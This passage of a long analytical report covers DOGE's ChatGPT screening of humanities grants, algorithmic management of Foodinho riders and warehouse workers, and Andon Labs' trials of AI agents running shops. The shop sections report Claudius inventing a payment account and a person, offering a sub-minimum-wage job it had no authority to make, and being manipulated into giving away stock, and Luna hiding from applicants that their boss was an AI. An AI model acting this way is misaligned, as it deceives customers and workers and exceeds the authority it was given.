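The government's lawyers defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders, end grants associated with DEI and reduce spending. They denied that DOGE had classified anyone by race or sex, and argued that the court should ask only whether the choices had a rational basis. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set different priorities for future grants within the limits of the law, but she objected to taking back existing grants on grounds that contradicted what Congress had written.

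The government's best chance on appeal may be its argument that a dispute over cancelled grants is really about contracts, and so belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court took a similar view of other grant cases, though the justices were badly divided in the second. McMahon found those cases different because the plaintiffs before her relied on the Constitution and did not ask for payment. If a higher court disagreed, it could overturn much of her decision without considering ChatGPT.

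On the day of the ruling, WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. The next day a White House spokesman called the decision "egregiously wrong" and said the administration expected to win as the case went on, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *DOGE’s cuts to Jewish humanities grants were unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026). The scholarly societies have a separate appeal over NEH offices and programmes that the government closed. ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026) gives the hearing date for that appeal as 29 May 2026.

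### How much the software mattered

ChatGPT probably changed the outcome for only a few grants. On the day he met NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years, with about $322 million unpaid that the government could "presumably" claw back. Wolfson testified that DOGE later made clear it wanted to cancel any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not the grant concerned DEI.

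The final numbers support the same conclusion. McMahon counts 1,057 cancelled grants that had a DEI label, either from the staff's ratings or from ChatGPT. DOGE cancelled roughly 420 others that had no such label. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so the table assumes that none of the roughly 40 grants that were kept had a label.

| | Cancelled | Spared | Share cancelled |
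|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled DEI | 1,057 | 0 | 100% |
| Not labelled DEI | about 420 | about 40 | about 91% |

Nine in ten of the grants that ChatGPT did not label as DEI were cancelled anyway, so a "No" offered very little protection, and the label does not appear to have determined which grants were cancelled. The figures are approximate, and we cannot tell from them what DOGE would have done if ChatGPT had answered "No" a thousand times. Officials might then have found it awkward to describe the cancellations as a campaign against DEI.

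The software did not save much work either. At half a minute each, one person could have read all 1,162 descriptions in under ten hours. Reading the applications at half an hour each would have taken the same person more than 14 working weeks. DOGE saved that time by not opening the applications, which did not require ChatGPT.

ChatGPT provided a written reason for each grant. These reasons made the spreadsheet look as if someone had considered each project individually, and McDonald treated it that way when he argued with the rationales. A bare list of 1,477 numbers would have made it obvious that nobody had considered the projects one by one.

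The same spreadsheet later helped the plaintiffs. Fox and Cavanaugh had used self-deleting messages on Signal, a messaging app, but the ChatGPT prompt and answers survived in the files. The answers gave McMahon hundreds of examples in which the stated reason for labelling a project was its connection with a race, a religion or women. Without them, the plaintiffs would still have had Fox's keywords, Cavanaugh's list of Biden grants and McDonald's email. McMahon's finding that DOGE lacked authority would stand even if Fox had not used ChatGPT, because it depends mainly on that email and on who drew up the lists and sent the letters.

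## Delivery platforms and warehouses: who does what and when

Delivery platforms use software to sort workers all day, whereas the humanities endowment used it to help sort grants. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. It became known through delivery and taxi apps, but warehouses, shops and offices now use it too.

### From a forecast to the next assignment

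Suppose a delivery company expects 300 orders in one district between eight and nine on Saturday evening. A rider can complete about 2.5 orders an hour, so the software opens 120 places for that hour and lets riders book them. As orders arrive, it divides each one into small tasks: ride to the restaurant, collect the food, ride to the customer, hand it over. It matches the order to a rider, perhaps the nearest one with a suitable vehicle, and sets the pace through the delivery time it quotes the customer. It also records every step and uses these records to calculate a score for each rider. Riders with high scores choose their hours first the following week.

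A human dispatcher could make these choices separately, but software links them, so a mistake in one step carries over to the next. If only 240 orders arrive that evening, the 120 riders complete an average of two each instead of 2.5, and those paid per delivery lose a fifth of their expected earnings. If the score counts completed orders, the riders also fall behind those from busier districts when they next book, although nobody has found anything wrong with their work.

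In *The impact of AI on the nature and quality of jobs*, Nurski and Hoffmann point out that automating a manager's tasks also changes the jobs of the people under that manager, including their autonomy, their workload and the skills they use.

### A rider's score at Glovo

Foodinho delivers food in Italy for the Spanish company Glovo, which supplies the same platform to all its subsidiaries. In December 2022, Foodinho counted 36,545 riders who had delivered at least one order that year. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the company in 2021 and again in 2024, and its decisions describe in unusual detail how a platform manages people.

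The first decision covered two automated systems, according to LexBlog's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms* (2021). An "excellence" score determined riders' access to delivery slots, which usually lasted an hour, and an algorithm called Jarvis assigned orders. Foodinho later changed the score. The table compares the score's earlier weights, from Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, with the later ones for Florence, from Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024). Other cities had different weights.

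| What counted | Earlier score | Later score in Florence |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Customer ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Ratings from restaurants and shops | 5% | not used |
| Work in high-demand hours | 35% | 17% |
| Productivity on the platform | 35% | not used |
| Missed bookings | not used | 5% |

Foodinho told inspectors that the later score covered the last 28 days on which a rider had used the platform and gave recent days more weight. It said there were six high-demand hours a week, generally at dinner time on Saturday and Sunday, and that booking opened at 4 p.m. on Mondays and Thursdays. The company also said riders could cancel without penalty until a minute before a slot began, so they lost points only if they neither cancelled nor turned up.

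Each measure ran from 0 to 5, and the software rescaled it against all the riders in the city. If the lowest value was 4 and the highest was 5, a rider with 4.2 received a score of 1. Riders were therefore competing with each other, and if everyone improved by the same amount, nobody's score rose.

Two hypothetical riders in Florence never miss a booking and always work the weekend dinners. One is a student with the best customer ratings in the city but few deliveries, so she gets 1 for orders and 5 for everything else. The other works full time and gets 2 for customer ratings and 5 for everything else. Before the software rescales the totals, the student has 3.20 and the full-timer has 4.01, so the full-timer books first. The student takes what is left, probably quieter hours with fewer orders, and this keeps down her score for orders, which counts most towards her total.

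Foodinho had commercial reasons for these criteria, since it needs riders when demand is high. But a rider who can never work weekend evenings, perhaps because of young children, loses 17% of the score, which limits it to 4.15 out of 5 before the final rescaling. After the first investigation, the authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million and told it to check that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021).

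Riders could see how many customers had given them a thumbs up or a thumbs down, but not which customers or for which orders. A rider who thought a rating was unfair could only send the support team a general complaint. The company said turning down an order did not affect the score, so riders kept some freedom during a shift.

### What the authority found about human review

In 2021, the authority found that Foodinho had broken Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That article gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to have a person intervene, to state their view and to contest the outcome.

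The second investigation began after press reports about Sebastian Galassi, a rider who died after a road accident while delivering for Foodinho in Florence in October 2022. The company said an employee disabled his account by hand so that nobody else could use it. The platform then automatically sent him the standard deactivation message, which the company called an error. The employee had to select a reason from a list that did not include death, and chose "other". A person made the decision, for a sensible reason, but the software limited how the employee could record it and how the company communicated it.

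Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in 2022 and temporarily blocked 53,861. The number of temporary blocks is higher than the number of active riders, so some riders were presumably counted more than once. Riders could be blocked for an expired document, missed training or too much undeposited cash. Some of the checks, such as those on medical examinations, may have protected riders. The software sent block notices automatically, and staff became involved only when a rider supplied what was missing.

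The company described a fuller procedure for suspected fraud. The rider received an email, had six days to reply, and could not use the account in the meantime. Staff read any reply and either restored the account or closed it. A rider could therefore lose income before anyone had considered her explanation, though a platform that suspects fraud has some reason to act quickly.

The authority found the safeguards inadequate. QuotidianoPiù (2024) reports that a standard message failed to tell riders that they could contest the decision and ask for their account to be restored. Three years after the authority's first decision, Foodinho was also still scoring riders and assigning orders without giving riders the right to obtain human intervention and challenge the outcome. Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* lists Article 22(3) among the provisions behind the new €5 million fine. The authority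 also ordered the company to prevent improper and discriminatory uses of customer ratings, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that Foodinho said it would not contest the measures and would pay a reduced fine, and that the authority gave it 90 more days to comply.

Human review is easier to arrange for a blocked account than for a low score, because a rider whose account stops working knows something has happened and can ask why. A rider who opens the app on Monday at four and finds the good hours gone may not know whether her score was too low or the hours were popular. As with the unopened reports at the hotline, there is no refusal to appeal against. The authority could examine this part of the system only because it had access to the company's computers.

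### Inside a warehouse

In *KI und algorithmisches Management im europäischen Dienstleistungssektor*, a study of European service industries, Rolf uses the warehouse-management systems of Infor and Blue Yonder as examples of software for on-site work. Such a system typically tracks where every item is stored. It groups customers' orders into picking lists, arranges the stops into a walking route and sends them in that order to a worker's handheld scanner. Each scan confirms one item and brings up the next. If the employer also measures performance with the software, the software compares the time between scans with a standard time for the job.

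The worker no longer chooses which item to fetch next, which way to walk or whether to do the heavy items early in the shift. She can still slow down or pause, but the gap between scans shows it. The supervisor no longer decides things like who works in which aisle, which orders go out first and when to move people from picking to packing. The software may also identify slow workers, which a supervisor once did by watching. Supervisors still train people, deal with breakdowns and speak to workers the software has marked as slow, often by a standard the supervisors didn't set.

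Suppose the standard is 60 items an hour, and a worker spends six minutes clearing a fallen pallet from an aisle. If she otherwise keeps to the standard, she picks 54 items and her record shows 90%. A supervisor who was there knows she fell short because she was preventing an accident, but a manager who sees only the report does not. The software may let the supervisor choose a reason for lost time from a list, which solves the problem if the list includes a suitable one. Otherwise, workers soon learn to leave fallen pallets where they are, because clearing them lowers their recorded rate.

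FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024) surveyed more than 6,000 trade-union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% experienced at least one form of algorithmic management, and they reported less autonomy, a greater workload and more stress. Union members may not be typical of all workers. Warehouses were also stressful before they had such software, so the survey does not show how much of the stress the software causes.

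### How many workplaces use it

In 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It asked about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Instruction includes assigning schedules, tasks and clients. The table, from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, gives the share of managers whose firms had at least one tool of each type. The European figures are averages for France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

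| | Any tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Four European countries | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools, while most of the Japanese firms with any of the tools had only one type. Across all six countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good performance and 14% to punish poor performance.

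These figures include very simple software, which need not use AI. The OECD acknowledges that its broad definition explains the high rates. A shop that uses a program to fill in the weekly rota counts as a user, as would a company with Foodinho's combination of scoring, booking and assignment. The survey is therefore good evidence that managers use software almost everywhere, but not that most firms manage people as a delivery platform does.

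Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used these tools had at least one concern about them. The most common was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), and the next were that the software's logic was hard to follow and that workers' health was inadequately protected (27% each). Managers who benefit from a tool have little reason to exaggerate its faults, so these concerns deserve some weight.

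The European Commission's Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026 covered small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger "mid-caps". The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reports that 42% already used AI or algorithmic management, mostly in a limited and experimental way, and another 21% planned to. The most common use was customer service, which need not involve managing staff. According to the article, 36% of users monitored performance and productivity with the tools, and 30% used them for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. If these percentages are indeed shares of users, about 15% of all firms surveyed used the tools for monitoring and about 13% for logistics, planning and scheduling.

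As in the OECD survey, the tools need not use AI. They also include tools that only make recommendations, according to dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026). Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru* reports that 90% of firms said people made the decisions, while 2% used fully automated systems. Almost half (49%) did not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff. The 90% may include firms whose managers approve whatever the software proposes without reviewing it.

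Surveys of employees produce lower figures. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which uses a 2024 survey, finds that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18% and determines the working hours of 10%. These figures are compatible with the OECD's, because a firm counts as a user if it has one tool in one department, even though most of its staff may never encounter it. Some employees may also not know that software monitors them.

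Employees managed in these ways reported more job strain, which Eurofound defines as demands that exceed a worker's support and other resources. The link was strongest for scheduling and monitoring, and weakest for allocating tasks. Among workers already under strain, those under automated monitoring also reported more exhaustion and more conflict between work and family. Employers may be more likely to introduce monitoring where work is already hectic, so the software is not necessarily the cause. Still, these differences suggest that being told what to do next bothers people less than being constantly monitored.

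### When following the software is the default

Surveys reveal little about how people respond when they disagree with the software. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States who had used a workplace system for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in what the researchers call management, a group that included two crew members at a chain, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply-chain analyst. The interviews took place at the participants' workplaces and lasted about an hour and a half each. Participants also demonstrated how they used the system.

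The researchers distinguish three roles for the software. In healthcare it was an assistant, because doctors kept the final decision. In finance it was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain refusals they had not made and often didn't understand. In the five management cases it acted as a manager, and workers said that compliance was the default. Departing from the software needed more explanation than following it, and the recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

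Staff did not always follow a default of this kind. One crew member said that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after somebody came to check, then went back to what they preferred. The supply-chain analyst complained that people who ignored the software disrupted everyone else's work. His complaint was reasonable, because a worker sees her own assignment but not the others that depend on it. In the Polish job centres, a clerk who did not correct a wrong profile harmed only that client, whereas a warehouse worker who ignores a sensible instruction may leave a colleague waiting.

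The crew member also wondered why the same person always worked at the bar. A single assignment needs no justification, but the same one every day might reflect skill, favouritism or a quirk of the data. Nobody could find out which without seeing the criteria and several weeks of assignments. Explaining one assignment, or even being able to override it, would not have answered the question. The crew member also missed talking to managers and colleagues, which was how workers used to negotiate exceptions and learn the job.

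The term "default" overstates the evidence for compliance, which comes from five people. Lee and colleagues recruited them and the other participants through university mailing lists and workplace flyers. The researchers also classified recommendation systems as managers when an organisation expected staff to follow them and to justify departures, so compliance was partly a matter of definition.

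### Gains, and a test of consultation

Some workers prefer instructions from software. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, by Bai, Dai and colleagues, describes field experiments on this, including one in a retail distribution warehouse. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, productivity rose by an average of 17.9% when workers were led to believe that an algorithm had set their workload. Because the change was in what workers believed, the gain cannot be credited to better assignments, and it might shrink if workers came to distrust the algorithm, as the crew at the chain seem to have done.

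*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) cites mixed research on AI management. In some studies, it raised productivity because workers valued its consistency and impartiality, particularly if they expected a human manager to be biased. Other studies were less favourable, and the paper notes that real working conditions are hard to reproduce in the laboratory. Much probably depends on whom the software replaces. A rider whose dispatcher gave the best hours to friends may gain from even a crude formula. But the finding in the paper's title suggests that employers could keep some of the benefit by paying workers less.

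In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the tools improved their own decisions, mainly because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. American managers commonly thought the software reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

An employer may be able to keep the productivity gains from algorithmic management without making the work worse. Milanez, in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested this before any real system was introduced. Workers from three German manufacturing firms took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated system, which the researchers could alter to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works council, the elected body that represents a firm's employees, then discussed how the system should be designed. They agreed on a design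 that they thought would preserve the productivity gains and improve the workers' jobs.

The result is promising, mainly because the people the system would affect helped to choose its design. But it rests on the participants' judgement of a simulation, not on output or sick leave after a year of use. German works councils also have legal rights that riders on a delivery platform usually lack, and managers may be more generous in an experiment than with a real budget.

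An opinion article in Social Europe argues that unions should bargain over algorithms that organise work, as they do over pay and hours. It argues that consultation is not enough, because an employer can ask for comments shortly before installation and ignore them. The EU's Platform Work Directive, its planned Quality Jobs Act and California's SB 947 all deal with parts of this problem. At Foodinho, for example, riders could do little about a single customer's rating, but their representatives could have asked why weekend dinners counted for 17% of the score, and whether a rider with small children might earn those points on a Tuesday.

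## AI agents put in charge of a small business

Somebody chose the weights in Foodinho's rider score, but an AI agent that runs a shop may have no such weights. Its owner gives it a goal, such as making a profit, and the language model works out how to pursue it. Since 2025, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has tried this with vending machines, a boutique and a café. It worked on the vending machines with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

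### A goal in place of a formula

An agent works in a loop. The software gives the model its instructions, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a next step, perhaps a web search or a message to a supplier. The software carries out that step and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before it writes the next step. Within this loop, the agent splits the goal into tasks, puts them in order and may give some to people or other agents.

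Suppose three messages reach a snack shop in the same minute. The cola is running out, one customer offers a high price for a rare drink, and another complains about a late delivery. Fixed dispatch software would handle them in an order set by rules that an auditor could read beforehand. An AI agent's order depends on its training, the wording of its instructions and whatever else is in the record, so it might answer the complaint first today and reorder the cola first tomorrow. The auditor can read the agent's instructions in advance and its log afterwards. But to find out its priorities before it starts work, she would have to put it in the same situation many times and count how often it handled each message first, much as Park did with management dilemmas.

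A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so agents that run for weeks keep notes and look things up. A rule an agent wrote in April affects a decision in July only if the agent retrieves it, and this has caused trouble in several of the trials.

### The office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The model was told that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff from Andon Labs would restock the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. The published instructions did not explain how to weigh profit against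 keeping customers happy.

The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It also had an email tool for ordering goods and requesting labour. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

Claudius responded well to requests. When somebody asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. After an employee asked, not very seriously, for a cube of tungsten, an unusually dense metal, others wanted one too, and Claudius started selling what it called "specialty metal items". It also refused orders for sensitive goods. But customers' requests determined much of what it did, and it rarely looked for ways to make a profit on its own initiative.

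One customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind, and so missed a profit of $85. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

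Employees also talked Claudius into discounts. It gave Anthropic staff 25% off, which meant losing money on anything priced less than a third above cost. When one employee pointed out that staff were 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The steepest loss came from a large purchase of metal cubes, which it priced below what it had paid.

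On 31 March and 1 April 2025, the agent cited a conversation with a nonexistent person named Sarah at Andon Labs and promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never established what triggered this behaviour.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but that better tools and models could fix many of the failures. It suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests. If so, the vendor's training shaped how generous the model was as a shopkeeper, because its instructions did not say how generous to be.

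### A manager for the shopkeeper

Results improved in the second phase, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025). Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the business, which had opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

Anthropic had changed much more than the model. The stock list now always showed each item's cost. The agent could compare suppliers in a web browser, keep customer records, set reminders and collect payment before ordering, though it still needed a person to make purchases. Anthropic considers an instruction to check prices and delivery times before answering a request one of the most effective changes. Prices rose and promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Some of the improvement therefore came from writing priorities down again. The changes overlapped, and the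 employees were also getting tired of haggling, so the results do not show how much the newer models contributed.

The company also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week and required Claudius to report back. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the full price of a sale, while a discount gave up only part of it. Seymour refused over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Some mornings, staff found that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Seymour's management.

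Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, which made it a poor check. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. A third agent, Clothius, was more useful. It designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit, and left Claudius to sell food and drink. Anthropic attributes Clothius's success partly to this clear division of work.

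After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius also offered to hire them as its security officer at $10 an hour. The wage was below California's minimum, and Claudius had no authority to make the offer. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agent in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

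### A boutique with human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. The company told Luna to make a profit, although its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, did not expect one, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

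The founders signed the lease and helped with permits, while Luna chose the logo, interior, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* quotes the company's claim that Luna had job advertisements online within five minutes. Luna turned down applicants who had studied computer science or physics because they lacked retail experience, and offered jobs to about half of the people it interviewed by phone. When it began interviewing the two people it eventually hired, it did not tell them that their only boss would be an AI. It also scheduled no one for the opening day, but got one of them to come in at the last minute.

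Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, on matters such as contacting vendors, setting prices and scheduling staff. When a tool breaks or the strategy is uncertain, the agent asks "the Board", which appears to mean the people at Andon Labs.

The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Five months' rent alone comes to $37,500. If Andon Labs pays the rent or the wages from another account, the real loss is considerably larger. An SFGate reporter who visited in September found no customers, according to Slashdot.

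### How the agent came to dismiss someone

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person. Pirate Wires visited the shop, where another employee confirmed the dismissal. The published logs suggest that people had a large part in the decision.

Luna had written a staff handbook after somebody asked whether the shop had any rules. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness to reduced hours or dismissal. Luna then stopped applying the policy. The employee once wrote that they would arrive at 10:45, and Luna answered that this was no problem because the shop was always quiet between ten and eleven. The employee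 clocked in at 11:08.

Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), it also asked the agent to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the policy and proposed a verbal warning, since it had no record of an earlier formal step. It recommended dismissing the employee only after staff told it that formal conversations had already taken place. People at the company reviewed this recommendation and carried it out.

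Mint reports that Luna at first excused every incident without a warning, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports months of warnings and extra training before the dismissal. In either case, Andon Labs supplied the fact that changed the recommendation from a warning to a dismissal. Its question about the right fit was also rather leading, though less so than Justin Fox's use of "at all" when he asked ChatGPT about humanities grants.

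At Andon Market, people had to tell the software about the employee's lateness, whereas in most of the earlier cases software determined which matters people saw. A spreadsheet that counted late arrivals would have flagged the employee on the third one, without any judgement. Luna could apply the policy sensibly once it was reading it, and a verbal warning was arguably a fairer first response than the dismissal its owners seem to have had in mind.

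Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other current models and said that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. This is evidence that the result did not depend on one model. But if each replay included the prompts from staff, it tested only what a model recommends when somebody asks about dismissal, and Luna's failure was that it did not raise the question itself. To test for that failure, the company would have to replay the weeks of late arrivals without prompts from staff and see which models acted.

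The company acknowledges that this was a single event and that it had to remind the agent to act. It also stands to gain from the story. The founders told Observer they were "quite sure" that AI would become capable of managing. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for its maker. Still, a company that wanted only to advertise AI managers would be unlikely to have published the lost handbook.

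### Eggs and holiday requests in Stockholm

Andon Labs runs a similar trial in Stockholm, where a café opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini model. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that directs other agents handling purchasing, customer messages and logistics. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed applicants by telephone and made offers.

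*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how its AI agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones spoiled too quickly. The baristas display the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they call the Hall of Shame.

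They could stop Mona from cooking the eggs, but it had already bought them. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for arrangements in which workers answer for the results of decisions made by software. A barista who has to explain to a customer why a fresh sandwich contains canned tomatoes is in that position.

According to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, one barista told AFP that his pay was good but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. Some of Luna's staff in San Francisco used harsher words, and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes a description of the experience as "nauseating and disgusting".

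The café had made more than $5,700 in sales by May but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Many of its 50 to 80 daily customers came out of curiosity, so its sales are a poor guide to how an ordinary café would do. In San Francisco, Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so nobody's livelihood depends on the agent alone. Workers without that guarantee might obey a bad instruction more readily, or complain less.

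### Who should delegate to whom

Mona would have wasted less food if it had asked a barista before ordering. An older experiment, reported in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022), helps explain when an AI can decide well what to pass to a person. People and an image-recognition system classified pictures. In one arrangement, people chose which pictures to hand to the AI, and in another, the AI chose which to hand to people. The AI on its own was better than the people, and the pair beat it only when the AI did the delegating. People delegated badly because they misjudged which pictures they could classify themselves, not because they distrusted the AI.

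In an invented example, an AI classifies 80 of 100 pictures correctly and a person classifies 70 correctly. The AI is confident about 75 pictures and gets 70 of them right, but it gets only 10 of the other 25 right. If it passes those 25 to the person and she gets 16 right, the pair scores 86. If the person delegates instead, and can't tell which pictures she is good at, her choices are no better than random. If she keeps 50, she gets 35 right and the AI gets 40 of the other 50 right. Their total of 75 is lower than the 80 the AI scores alone.

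The AI's advantage came from identifying the cases it was likely to get wrong. That system is now several generations old, and it sorted pictures that had a correct answer. The shops are a rougher test of delegation with newer models, and the advantage is much less evident there. An agent that gives a wrong answer without any sign of doubt will not pass the question to someone who knows better. Luna refers problems it detects, such as a broken tool, to the Board, but it did not detect that it had stopped consulting its handbook. Mona evidently did not treat the eggs as a doubtful case.

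Delegation also helps only if the other party makes different mistakes from the agent's. A barista, for example, knows what happens to an egg in a high-speed oven. Seymour Cash had no comparable advantage over Claudius, but Clothius had its own tools and a separate job.

A fairer test of today's agents would be to give an agent several hundred decisions for which the shop's owners already know the right answers, and record which ones it refers to a person. The owners could then let an experienced shop manager choose which decisions to hand to the agent, and compare the results.

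### Better models and clearer goals

Some of these failures clearly came from a lack of ability. An agent told to make a profit should sell the Irn-Bru and should not sell tungsten at a loss, so its instructions were enough to settle both decisions. Newer models with better tools largely stopped losing money in the office shop. Memory has improved less than one might expect, since Luna and Mona both lost track of things in 2026 that could have been kept on a paper calendar. This is also a technical problem, and later models or a simple reminder may well solve it.

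When the late employee opens the shop at eleven instead of ten on a quiet morning, the shop may lose a few dollars, but finding and training a replacement costs more. An agent that considers only profit could reasonably keep the employee, while an owner who values reliability, or fairness to colleagues who arrive on time, might not. A more capable model may be better at guessing what its owner would want, but it cannot work out the owner's preference from an instruction to make money.

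An experiment could test whether the errors came from the model's lack of ability or from the goal it was given. Andon Labs could run an older and a newer model through the same month of events, each once with the bare goal and once with a written order of priorities, such as staff welfare first, then opening hours, then sales. Errors that disappear with the newer model under the bare goal would be failures of ability, while those that disappear only with written priorities would come from the goal.

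A vague goal could become more dangerous as agents become more capable. In an Inc. report that The Star republished, Petersson warned that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless" in following goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The early agents lost money largely because they were too eager to please. An agent that pursues profit harder might stop excusing late arrivals, but it might also ask a barista to pay for the milk to improve the accounts.

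For now, people at Andon Labs supply the missing priorities. Nova News reports that a company representative told AFP that the agent, Mona, had chosen a good salary for its staff, and that the company "would have stepped in" if Mona had not. Andon Labs therefore had a minimum standard for pay in mind and applied it by watching the agent, whereas an owner who watched less closely would have had to write the standard down.

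## AI companies: who chooses the next experiment

The companies that build AI agents also use them for their own research, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of that research the agents do. Outsiders can therefore follow this handover of work as it happens, whereas Bovens and Zouridis had to reconstruct the one at the Dutch grants office years later.

A research laboratory has more ideas for experiments than computing power to run them, so every experiment it runs takes the place of another. If a company worries that its chatbot flatters people, for example, somebody has to choose a question to study (such as why the chatbot agrees with false claims), choose an experiment that could answer it, interpret the result, and decide which lines of work to drop. An AI agent might make any of these four decisions, and the companies' figures do not always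 distinguish between them.

### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September, Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under a person's close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would also identify the problem, work out what to do, test a solution and put it into use.

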